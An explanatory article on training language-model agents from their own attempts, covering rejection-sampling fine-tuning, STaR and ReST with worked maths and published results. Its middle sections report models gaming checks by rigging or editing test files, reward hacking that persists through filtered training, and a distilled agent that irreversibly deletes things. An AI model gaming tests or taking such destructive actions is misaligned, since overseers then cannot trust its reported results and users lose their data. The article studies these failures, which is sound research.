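# Training agents on their own successes and failures: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST and direct preference optimisation compared

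## Agents, trajectories and learning from demonstrations

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment such as a shopping site, a computer terminal or a simulated kitchen. It works through a task over many steps and reads the result of each one. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are records of a person, a scripted solver or a stronger model completing the same kind of task. The model can then learn from its own attempts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), it imitates its successful attempts. ReST-style self-training repeats this over several rounds, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the failed attempts.

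All of these methods change the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this approach from changing only the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control code), which is quicker and easier to reverse.

### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the now-common agent loop in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought, which is free text about what to do next, and then an action, such as a search query or a shell command. The environment runs the action and returns an observation, such as a page of results. The observation is added to the context, which is the text the model reads before writing more, and the loop repeats. Thoughts change only the context, while actions can also change things outside it, for example by ordering the wrong product or deleting a file.

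The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

where $u$ is the instruction, $a_j$ is the model's $j$-th action together with the thought before it, and $o_j$ is the observation that follows. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. The probability of the trajectory is then a product over the agent's actions, each conditional on everything that came before it:

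$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

The product omits the probabilities of the environment's observations. Observations can vary, since the same search may return different results on different days, but their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Training therefore does not change them, and they cancel in any comparison of how likely two policies are to produce the same trajectory.

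### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that a model gives to example texts. When the examples are expert demonstrations, the older name for it is behavioural cloning. The trainer joins the instruction, actions and observations of a demonstration into one string of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ (a token is a word or piece of a word) and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{k} \mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)\, \log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k}) \right]$$

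Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $A$ is the set of tokens the agent wrote. The mask is the indicator $\mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)$, which equals 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. The model still receives the instruction and the web pages as context, but the loss does not include its predictions of them. Taking the logarithm of the product above gives the same sum, so minimising this loss means making the expert's trajectories as probable as possible.

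A loss mask can exclude a model's own mistakes as well as the environment's text. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) put a model's failed attempt into the context, followed by a stronger model's repair, and compute the loss only on the repair, so the model sees the mistake without learning to repeat it. The environment's text can also be used for training. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first train a model to predict what the environment will return after its actions, then fine-tune it on demonstrations. This produces better agents than training on the demonstrations alone.

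Imitation alone can improve an agent a good deal. With about 1,500 to 3,300 training tasks per environment, Song and colleagues raised the average reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100 on a shopping site and from 0 to 60.0 on household tasks. Part of what a model learns this way is to finish the task. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Before SFT it submitted a fix for 52.1% of the bugs and resolved 11.2%; afterwards it submitted one for 97.6% and resolved 22.9%. The share of submitted fixes that worked rose only from about 21% to 23%. This suggests that SFT improved the model's habits more than its skill at repairing code, although the untrained model may have submitted fixes mostly for the easier bugs.

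### Where demonstrations run out

Good demonstrations cost money. A stronger model can supply them cheaply, but it passes on its own gaps and biases, as *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out. The benefit of extra demonstrations is also hard to predict. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained very small agents from scratch on increasingly large sets of demonstrations. On household tasks in which the agent must notice an ambiguous instruction and ask about it, the 10-million-parameter agent completed 5.2% of tasks after training on the smallest set, 7.5% with a larger one and 67.2% with the largest. An agent five times its size completed only 41.0% after training on the largest set.

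More demonstrations of the same kind do not fill every gap either. Zhang and colleagues object that experts seldom make mistakes, so the learner never sees the consequences of a mistake or how to recover from one. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined seven existing training sets for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop, browser or phone. Four contained only perfect trajectories, and just one included explicit corrections, each immediately after an error that the dataset's makers had planted. Real errors take longer to become apparent. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues annotated, the median delay between the mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps.

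They then tested whether examples of recovery help. After fine-tuning on recoveries from real failures, a 35-billion-parameter model solved 24.5% of a set of desktop tasks in at least one of three tries, up from 9.2%. Fine-tuning on the same number of tokens of ordinary successful trajectories, from the same workflows, raised it only to 13.8%. However, *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared students trained on the shortest or the longest of several successful trajectories by a strong model for each of some 1,100 hard tasks. The longest trajectories contained more errors and recoveries, and students trained on them did worse. The two results may be compatible. The errors in the terminal study were incidental slips by the teacher, in trajectories that were also longer for other reasons, whereas Hu and colleagues located the step that caused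 each failure and trained only on a verified repair.

Recovery matters because errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and one wrong step ruins the task. Over 30 steps, it succeeds with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. Raising the per-step probability to 0.99 raises the success probability to 0.74. This is why *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) warns against reading small gains on short tasks as a sign of slowing progress.

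This calculation underestimates how often strong models succeed, because they can recover from some errors. In *GTAGym* (2026), researchers marked the first error in 565 attempts at video-game tasks. Two GPT models, Astra and Sol, got back on track within ten decisions in 65.7% and 49.3% of cases, while four other models did so in 22% to 26%. Over 30 steps, an agent that is right 98% of the time and repairs half its errors does as well as one that is right 99% of the time and repairs none. But the calculation also assumes that steps are independent, which can make it overestimate success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* showed that models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context. Larger models had the same weakness, although letting the model reason before answering reduced it.

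### DAgger, the classical remedy

Robotics researchers met this problem long before it arose with language models. An imitator learns in the states the expert visits but has to act in the states its own behaviour leads to, a mismatch called covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the worst case, in which a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 30$, that is 18 mistakes, compared with 0.6 if the error rate stayed at 0.02.

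Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds. The learner first imitates ordinary demonstrations. Then it acts for itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The labelled states join the dataset, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. If the expert can undo a typical slip within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

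Researchers disagree about whether plain imitation suffers so badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-analysed it with the logarithmic loss used in the SFT formula above. They found that the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task when the total payoff is bounded, as with a single mark for success at the end. Their main results assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, which is a strong assumption for a small model imitating a much larger one. They also expect interactive methods to bring real benefits in practice.

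Measurements on language-model agents show this drift. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and students already trained to imitate it 50 times each on ten programming tasks. They converted each history into a vector and compared the students' vectors with the expert's turn by turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. To reduce the drift, Li and colleagues used a version of DAgger in which the teacher takes some of the turns, fewer as training goes on, and labels all of them. Their 4-billion-parameter model resolved 27.3% of the bugs in a standard test, against 22.9% after SFT, and their 8-billion-parameter model resolved 29.8%, against 23.4%.

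DAgger still needs an expert to be available for every state the learner reaches. Without that help, an agent learning from its own attempts needs some other way to judge them.

### Verifiers and the supply of successes

The usual substitute is an outcome verifier, a program or model that checks only the end result of an attempt, such as a test suite for a bug fix. Li and colleagues write its output as $R \in \{0, 1\}$. Trajectories that pass are called positive, and those that fail are called negative. Some environments give a graded score instead, and the trainer has to decide what counts as success. Others give no usable signal. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly.

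Attempts are also either on-policy, meaning the current model produced them, or off-policy, meaning they came from another model or an earlier version of the same one. Demonstrations by an outside expert are off-policy from the start, while a model's own attempts begin on-policy and become off-policy as training changes the model.

How many positives a model can supply depends on how often it succeeds and how often it tries. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

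$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass@8 of $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, so eight attempts per task should produce at least one success on more than half the tasks. If the 10% is instead an average over tasks, and the model always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest, eight attempts solve no more tasks than one.

An agent's score depends on both the verifier and $k$, the number of runs allowed per task. Hu and colleagues report that GPT 5.5's score on a desktop benchmark rose from an official 45.1% to 85.0% when the judge read terminal output as well as screenshots. The 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, so some of the rise may come from the extra runs.

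### Test environments and a toy task

Most of the experiments that compare these methods on agents use one of four environments:

- WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent buys a product to match an instruction, and the score from 0 to 1 depends on how well the product's attributes and price fit. Demonstrations average 4.9 turns.
- ScienceWorld is a text world of elementary science experiments, such as boiling water, with partial credit for subgoals and an average of 14.4 turns.
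- ALFWorld is a text version of household chores, with an average of 10.1 turns and a simple pass or fail at the end.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to fix a real issue from a GitHub code repository, and unit tests decide whether the fix works. Attempts can run to 80 turns. SWE-bench Verified is a version of 500 tasks that people have checked.

The larger closed models that Xie and colleagues list score 77% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified, and newer models have appeared since. Training experiments mostly use far smaller models, which start with much lower scores.

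The methods are easier to compare on a task small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a shopping agent's only decision is whether to write a good search query or a bad one, and it does each with probability 0.5. The purchase succeeds with probability 0.6 after a good query and 0.2 after a bad one. There are four possible attempts, since either query can lead to success or failure.

| Query | Purchase | Probability |
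|---|---|---|
| Good | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Good | Fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Bad | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Bad | Fails | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

The success rate is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Training can change only the choice of query. The chances of 0.6 and 0.2, which cover everything that happens between the query and the purchase, stay fixed, so an agent that always wrote good queries would succeed 60% of the time. The verifier checks only the purchase, so it sometimes passes an attempt with a bad query and fails one with a good query.

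## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: imitating the attempts that succeed

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest way to use a verifier. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the attempts that pass, with the same loss as for expert demonstrations, and ignores the rest.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the method "rejection tuning", while *Agent Q* (2024) calls it "reinforced fine-tuning". "RFT" can also mean reinforcement fine-tuning, which is usually a form of online reinforcement learning in which the model makes new attempts at every update and can learn from its failures too.

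### One round, step by step

A round needs a model that already solves some of the tasks, and trainers usually get one by running SFT on demonstrations first. The round then goes as follows:

1. The trainer chooses a set of tasks that a verifier can check.
2. The model attempts each task $K$ times. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, has to be above zero, or the attempts will be nearly identical. A higher temperature brings more variety and more mistakes.
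3. The verifier marks each attempt, and the trainer discards the failures.
4. The trainer removes duplicates, meaning attempts that solve a task in the same way.
5. The trainer caps how many attempts each task can contribute.
6. The trainer fine-tunes the model on what remains, often together with the original demonstrations.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserAgent*, ran one such round on an agent that answers questions by browsing Wikipedia. They sampled four attempts per question and compared each answer with the reference answer. They kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts, and from each they took the correct attempt with the most reasoning steps, because they took more steps to mean deeper thinking. There is some reason to doubt that choice, since student models trained on the longest successful trajectories did worse in the comparison of terminal agents described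 earlier. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that the round improved on SFT alone, especially on questions that require combining several facts.

Trainers also differ over which model to fine-tune in the last step. Yu and colleagues continued from the model that had made the attempts, and mixed in some of the earlier demonstrations so it would not forget the answer format. Others train an earlier model on the enlarged dataset. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for computer-use agents, restarts from the same base model each time to avoid drift.

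### The objective and its first gradient step

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that made the attempts and $R(e)$ the verifier's mark of 0 or 1. RFT maximises

$$J_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid u)} \big[ R(e)\, \log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) \big]$$

This is the SFT objective with each trajectory weighted by its reward, a form that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also uses. Reinforcement learning instead tries to raise the success rate itself, $S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}[R(e)]$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient, known as the policy gradient, is

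$$\nabla S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid u)} \big[ R(e)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) \big]$$

The gradient of $J_{\text{RFT}}$ is the same expression, except that the attempts come from $\pi_0$ instead of $\pi_\theta$. The two policies are identical at the first update, so the first step of RFT is a policy-gradient step with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failed attempt's term is multiplied by zero, so the attempt becomes less likely only because successful attempts take up more of the total probability.

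The match is exact only if the trainer starts from the model that made the attempts, keeps every success and adds no demonstrations. Removing duplicates or capping tasks changes the weights. It also ends after the first step, because the model changes while the data stay the same. With enough training, the model comes to copy the frequencies in the kept set. Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far in an attempt, $Q(h,a)$ for the chance of eventual success if the agent takes action $a$ next and then carries on as before, and $V(h)$ for the average of $Q$ over the actions the agent might take. The copied policy is

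$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \pi_0(a \mid h)\, \frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

An action therefore becomes more likely if it leads to success more often than average, and less likely if it does so less often.

On the toy shopping task, 100 attempts yield on average 30 successes with a good query and 10 with a bad one. The kept set therefore has about 40 attempts, of which 75% contain a good query and 25% contain a bad query but succeeded by chance. An agent that copies this set writes good queries 75% of the time and succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.50$, up from 0.40.

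The toy task also shows why the agent stops there. Let $z$ be the log-odds of writing a good query. At the start, the slope of $J_{\text{RFT}}$ with respect to $z$ is $0.30 \times 0.5 - 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, which equals the slope of the true success rate. Once the agent writes good queries 75% of the time, the slope of $J_{\text{RFT}}$ is $0.30 \times 0.25 - 0.10 \times 0.75 = 0$, so training no longer changes the policy. The slope of the success rate at that point is still 0.075, which the trainer could estimate from fresh attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues more generally that without negative examples, the policy tends to stay near the one that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before the trainer has to sample again.

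For a single decision like this one, the gain from a round of RFT equals the variance of $Q$ across the agent's choices divided by its average success rate. Here that is $0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10$. If all the agent's choices are equally good, the round gains nothing, however often the agent fails.

### The original results on school mathematics

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, presenting the method as a simplified version of earlier ones. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training questions. The model writes each solution in one go, without an environment, so each attempt is a trajectory with a single action.

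They first ran SFT on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded any with a wrong final answer or an arithmetic error. To remove duplicates, they kept only one of any solutions that used the same equations in the same order. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human and sampled solutions together.

| Model | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Accuracy after RFT (%) | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
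|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained about 5 to 6 points each. The largest gained nothing, although it produced the most correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues cite the last column and argue that the 33-billion-parameter model had largely memorised the human solutions and kept reproducing them. At a temperature of 1.0 it produced 4.77 distinct solutions per question, but they did not search for the best temperature because sampling from a model of that size took a lot of compute.

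Other results support the idea that distinct solutions matter more than the total number. Removing duplicates took much less training time and gave similar accuracy to keeping them, slightly higher for three of the four models compared. More sampling helped, but with diminishing returns. Three attempts per question were enough to beat SFT by about 2 points, while going from one attempt to 100 increased LLaMA-7B's distinct solutions per question only from 1.17 to 5.25.

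Yuan and colleagues obtained the paper's most prominent result, 49.3% for LLaMA-7B, by pooling solutions from the four smaller models, which gave 12.84 distinct solutions per question. This is not strictly self-training, and some of the gain may come from learning from stronger models. But variety also seems to matter, because LLaMA-33B rose to 57.9% on a pool that came mostly from models weaker than itself.

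Sampling for a 7-billion-parameter model took only about 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 0.6 for SFT and 82,000 for pre-training LLaMA-7B. Agents need more resources per attempt, since each one may involve dozens of calls to an environment. That may be why NVIDIA's developer guide *Offline Training with Rollouts (SFT/DPO)* recommends a single low-temperature attempt per task when collecting data for SFT. Judging by the GSM8K results, this saves money but makes the data less varied.

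### Training with and without the filter

If the trainer skips the verifier and fine-tunes a model on all of its own attempts, the expected gradient at the start is zero, because the training data come from the model's own distribution. In theory, whatever the model learns in a round of RFT therefore comes from the filter.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) compared the two cases on an agent. The researchers built programming tasks from chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in nine GitHub repositories. GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, attempted the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own trajectories. GLM-4.6 also acted as the verifier, comparing the code from each attempt with the human developers' change and scoring it from 0 to 1. The model could revise its code up to three times using the verifier's comments, and the researchers discarded attempts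 that never reached 0.8. They trained one copy on filtered trajectories and one on unfiltered trajectories, with 1,181 queries each.

| Benchmark | Untuned GLM-4.6 | Tuned, unfiltered | Tuned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
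| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Filtering made a large difference, but the gain over the untuned model was only 0.016. All of it came from SciCode, which has only 65 main test problems, and the number solved there rose from about 4 to 11. The average on the other four benchmarks fell by 0.006. The result is strong evidence that filtering helps, but only weak evidence that a round of RFT improves a model this capable.

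The collapse without the filter is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to noise in the poor trajectories. But because the expected gradient is zero, a model that trains on its own unfiltered attempts should change little, at least at first. The fall from 0.608 to 0.090 on bug fixing looks more like a procedural failure, such as not submitting an answer, than a loss of programming knowledge. The training tasks were also unusually long and used different scaffolds from some of the tests, which may have contributed.

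The choice of tasks also mattered. In the main experiment, 239 trajectories from chains of pull requests raised GLM-4.6's average over six benchmarks from 0.441 to 0.475, while 2,786 trajectories from isolated pull requests lowered it to 0.315. If the researchers filtered both sets the same way, passing the verifier did not guarantee that a trajectory was worth imitating.

### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

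When every task gets the same number of attempts, the number of successes from each task is proportional to how often the model solves it. A task with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many training examples as one with a 10% rate. Most of those extra examples teach the model little, because they show what it already does almost every time.

Tong and colleagues measured this skew in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set of solutions sampled from GPT-3.5. They studied the part based on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The hardest level was the largest in the original collection, but after rejection sampling, 51.1% of those problems had no correct solution, and the level made up only 10.5% of the examples in this part.

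Their remedy is to keep sampling until each problem has a fixed number of correct solutions, such as 40, or a number proportional to its difficulty. A limit on total attempts stops the sampling on problems the model cannot solve. Models trained on these sets did better on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on an ordinary rejection-sampled set of the same size. The solutions came from a specialised mathematics model, so the experiment shows the value of balancing the training set but not of self-training. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses less compute by sampling two attempts at every problem, then ten at those still unsolved, then 100 at whatever remains.

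Balancing the tasks so that each contributes equally also changes what the first gradient step optimises. The step follows the average of $\nabla p_u / p_u$, where $p_u$ is the success rate on task $u$. This is the gradient of the average *logarithm* of the success rate, so raising one task's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%.

A task still adds nothing to the training data if the model fails on every attempt. If the model's true success rate is 1%, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time, and 100 attempts all fail 37% of the time.

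On such tasks the model produces many failures, which RFT discards. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, argue that this keeps the model from learning how reasoning goes wrong. They build training examples from wrong solutions, followed by a prompt to reflect and a correct solution, and report better results than RFT on mathematics, particularly on hard problems. But each example must still end with a correct solution, so a task without one can't be used for training.

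### Lucky and cheating successes

Some attempts pass by luck, as did the quarter of kept attempts in the toy task that contain bad queries. In longer tasks, a successful trajectory can include several useless or mistaken steps, and RFT makes all of these steps more likely. Later work by Setlur and colleagues measured such spurious steps, and some trainers now exclude them from the loss. Yuan and colleagues' check for arithmetic errors was a simple safeguard against the same problem.

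Cheating is a more serious problem, because a cheat can pass more reliably than an honest attempt. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30% of attempts and rigs the test in 1%, and the rigged attempts always pass. Cheats make up $0.01/0.31 \approx 3\%$ of the kept set. If the model solves a harder task honestly in only 2% of attempts and still rigs the test in 1%, cheats make up a third of the kept set. So when a trainer balances the data by collecting more successes from hard tasks, the extra successes are more likely to be cheats.

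Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied the effects of a small number of cheats. In their tasks, the model has to combine given numbers into a target number with basic arithmetic. It fills in one program file, and a second file tests the result. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or by making the test always return "true". The researchers can easily check whether the arithmetic is correct, but the filter checked only whether the test passed.

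Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The filter kept 15,599, of which about 1.2% were cheats. Models fine-tuned on this set hardly ever cheated at first. The researchers then trained these models with online reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Within 100 steps, several had begun to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in up to 96% of its attempts. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat from the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them.

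The result did not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B never took up cheating, and some smaller models cheated only occasionally. When Khalifa and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 examples and raised the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20%, three small models began cheating sooner. These cheats came from a stronger model, whereas in ordinary RFT a model trains on its own attempts and has cheats to imitate only if it already cheats sometimes.

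### Traits that survive the filter

A model can learn behaviour the trainer doesn't want even when the verifier is perfect. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one. The model did so in 28% of attempts. The researchers then sampled ten attempts per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked the final 146 with a mix of automatic judging and manual inspection.

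Fine-tuning the model on these solutions with the original system prompt in place made it cheat less, as one would expect. Fine-tuning it with the prompt removed from the training examples made it cheat more than before, on new problems of the same kind. The likely cause is that training without the prompt taught the model to reason about passing the tests even when not asked to. Half of the reasoning passages that precede the solutions mention the test cases, and in 32% the model states an intention to pass them.

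Some readers of the post suggested that filtering might instead have removed the problems that most invite cheating, leaving those where the model talks about cheating but has little chance to do it. Azarbal replied that with ten attempts per problem, the model often produced an honest solution even to the problems that invite cheating. The researchers did not test training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would separate the possible causes more clearly. The effect also depended on the starting model. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often.

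In RFT, trainers sometimes collect attempts with a helpful prompt and then remove it for training, so that the model learns to perform just as well without it. Azarbal and colleagues show that, through this change of prompt, the model can also pick up effects of the original prompt that the verifier never checks. They think this almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today.

In that experiment, a reader could find the unwanted trait in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between models even when the text seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model prompted to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything other than numbers. A "student", usually a copy of the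 same base model, trains on the lists and then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how complex its changes to the model can be. In their tests on small open models, the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. They could not run the same test on the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

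Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that agents can pick up dangerous habits in a similar way. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to prefer deleting things, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as listing files. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. In a simulated environment, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts at ambiguous tasks, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The fairest comparison is the 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned from the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions.

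The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler test without an environment, three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Dang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so their results do not show whether the habit would also be passed on with full fine-tuning. They could not identify how it was passed on. One possibility is the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so which tasks remained may have revealed something about the teacher. However, larger models passed on the habit even when the filter removed little.

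A model that trains on its own attempts under an unchanged prompt has no separate teacher to pick up a new habit from. The risk arises when a differently prompted or differently trained version of the model makes the attempts. When Dang and colleagues used a second model to inspect the filtered plans, it flagged only one in 1,200 as suspicious, and removing that plan did not reduce the transfer. They therefore recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, instead of relying on inspection of the training data.

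## Repeating the cycle: STaR, ReST and ReST-EM

A round of RFT stops improving the agent once the agent has learned to reproduce the kept attempts, even if it could still learn from new ones. In ReST-style self-training, the trainer collects new attempts by sampling from the updated model, filters them, fine-tunes the model on those that remain, and repeats the cycle.

The first round left the toy shopping agent writing good queries 75% of the time, with a success rate of 0.50. A hundred attempts by this agent yield on average 45 successes with a good query and 5 with a bad one. An agent that copies them writes good queries 90% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.56. The next round brings the rate to 0.586, and the one after that to 0.595. Each round multiplies the odds of a good query by $0.6/0.2 = 3$, so after $k$ rounds the success rate is

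$$S_k = 0.2 + 0.4\,\frac{3^k}{3^k + 1}$$

This approaches 0.60 without passing it, because 0.60 is the success rate of the best query the agent knows how to write.

For any single decision, $k$ rounds of exact copying lead to the policy

$$\pi_k(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,Q(b)^k}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$. An action that starts with probability zero stays there, however good it is. Rare actions are in danger too. Suppose the shopping agent could also write an excellent query, which succeeds 90% of the time, but does so only once in 1,000 attempts. With unlimited sampling, the excellent query would gain on the good one by a factor of 1.5 per round and become about as common after 15 rounds. With 100 attempts per round, there is a 90% chance that it does not appear in the first round at all, and an agent that copied the kept set exactly would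 never write it again. Real models do not copy exactly, and they may arrive at an untried action by generalising from other tasks. But no filter can select an action that is missing from the attempts.

### STaR: retrying with the answer as a hint

Whole tasks can drop out in the same way. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR* that the loop stops improving a model once the model fails to solve any new training problems. They address this by giving the model the answers to the problems it failed to solve.

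In each round, the model first attempts every problem once, using a prompt that contains a few worked examples. It decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token. If its final answer is wrong, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt and must write reasoning that leads to that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. They then delete the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided, and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the hinted and unhinted solutions together. The fine-tuned model makes the attempts for the next round.

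The STaR paper tested this loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, accuracy reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% for a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. Hints raised the share of training questions with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%. On the GSM8K word problems, hints added solutions for only 0.5% of the training set and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, so knowing the final number evidently did not help GPT-J much to find the steps.

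Hints helped most clearly in a simpler task, adding two numbers digit by digit. Without hints, the model generally had to master numbers of one length before it learned to add numbers one digit longer. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

A model that has seen the answer can write reasoning that does not support it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning in preliminary experiments. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, since a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of giving hints, and the resulting models were worse than those trained on greedy attempts alone. Yuan and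 colleagues sampled at 0.7 in the original RFT experiments and did well. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-J solved only about 3% of GSM8K before training, so flukes made up a large share of its successes.

Hints are also hard to use with agents. A mathematics problem has a short answer that can be included in the prompt, but a household chore does not, and the answer to a bug report would be the patch itself.

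### ReST: a filter that tightens

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) named this family of methods in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They worked on machine translation, where no program can simply mark an output right or wrong, so they used a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good a translation is. They scaled its scores to between 0 and 1.

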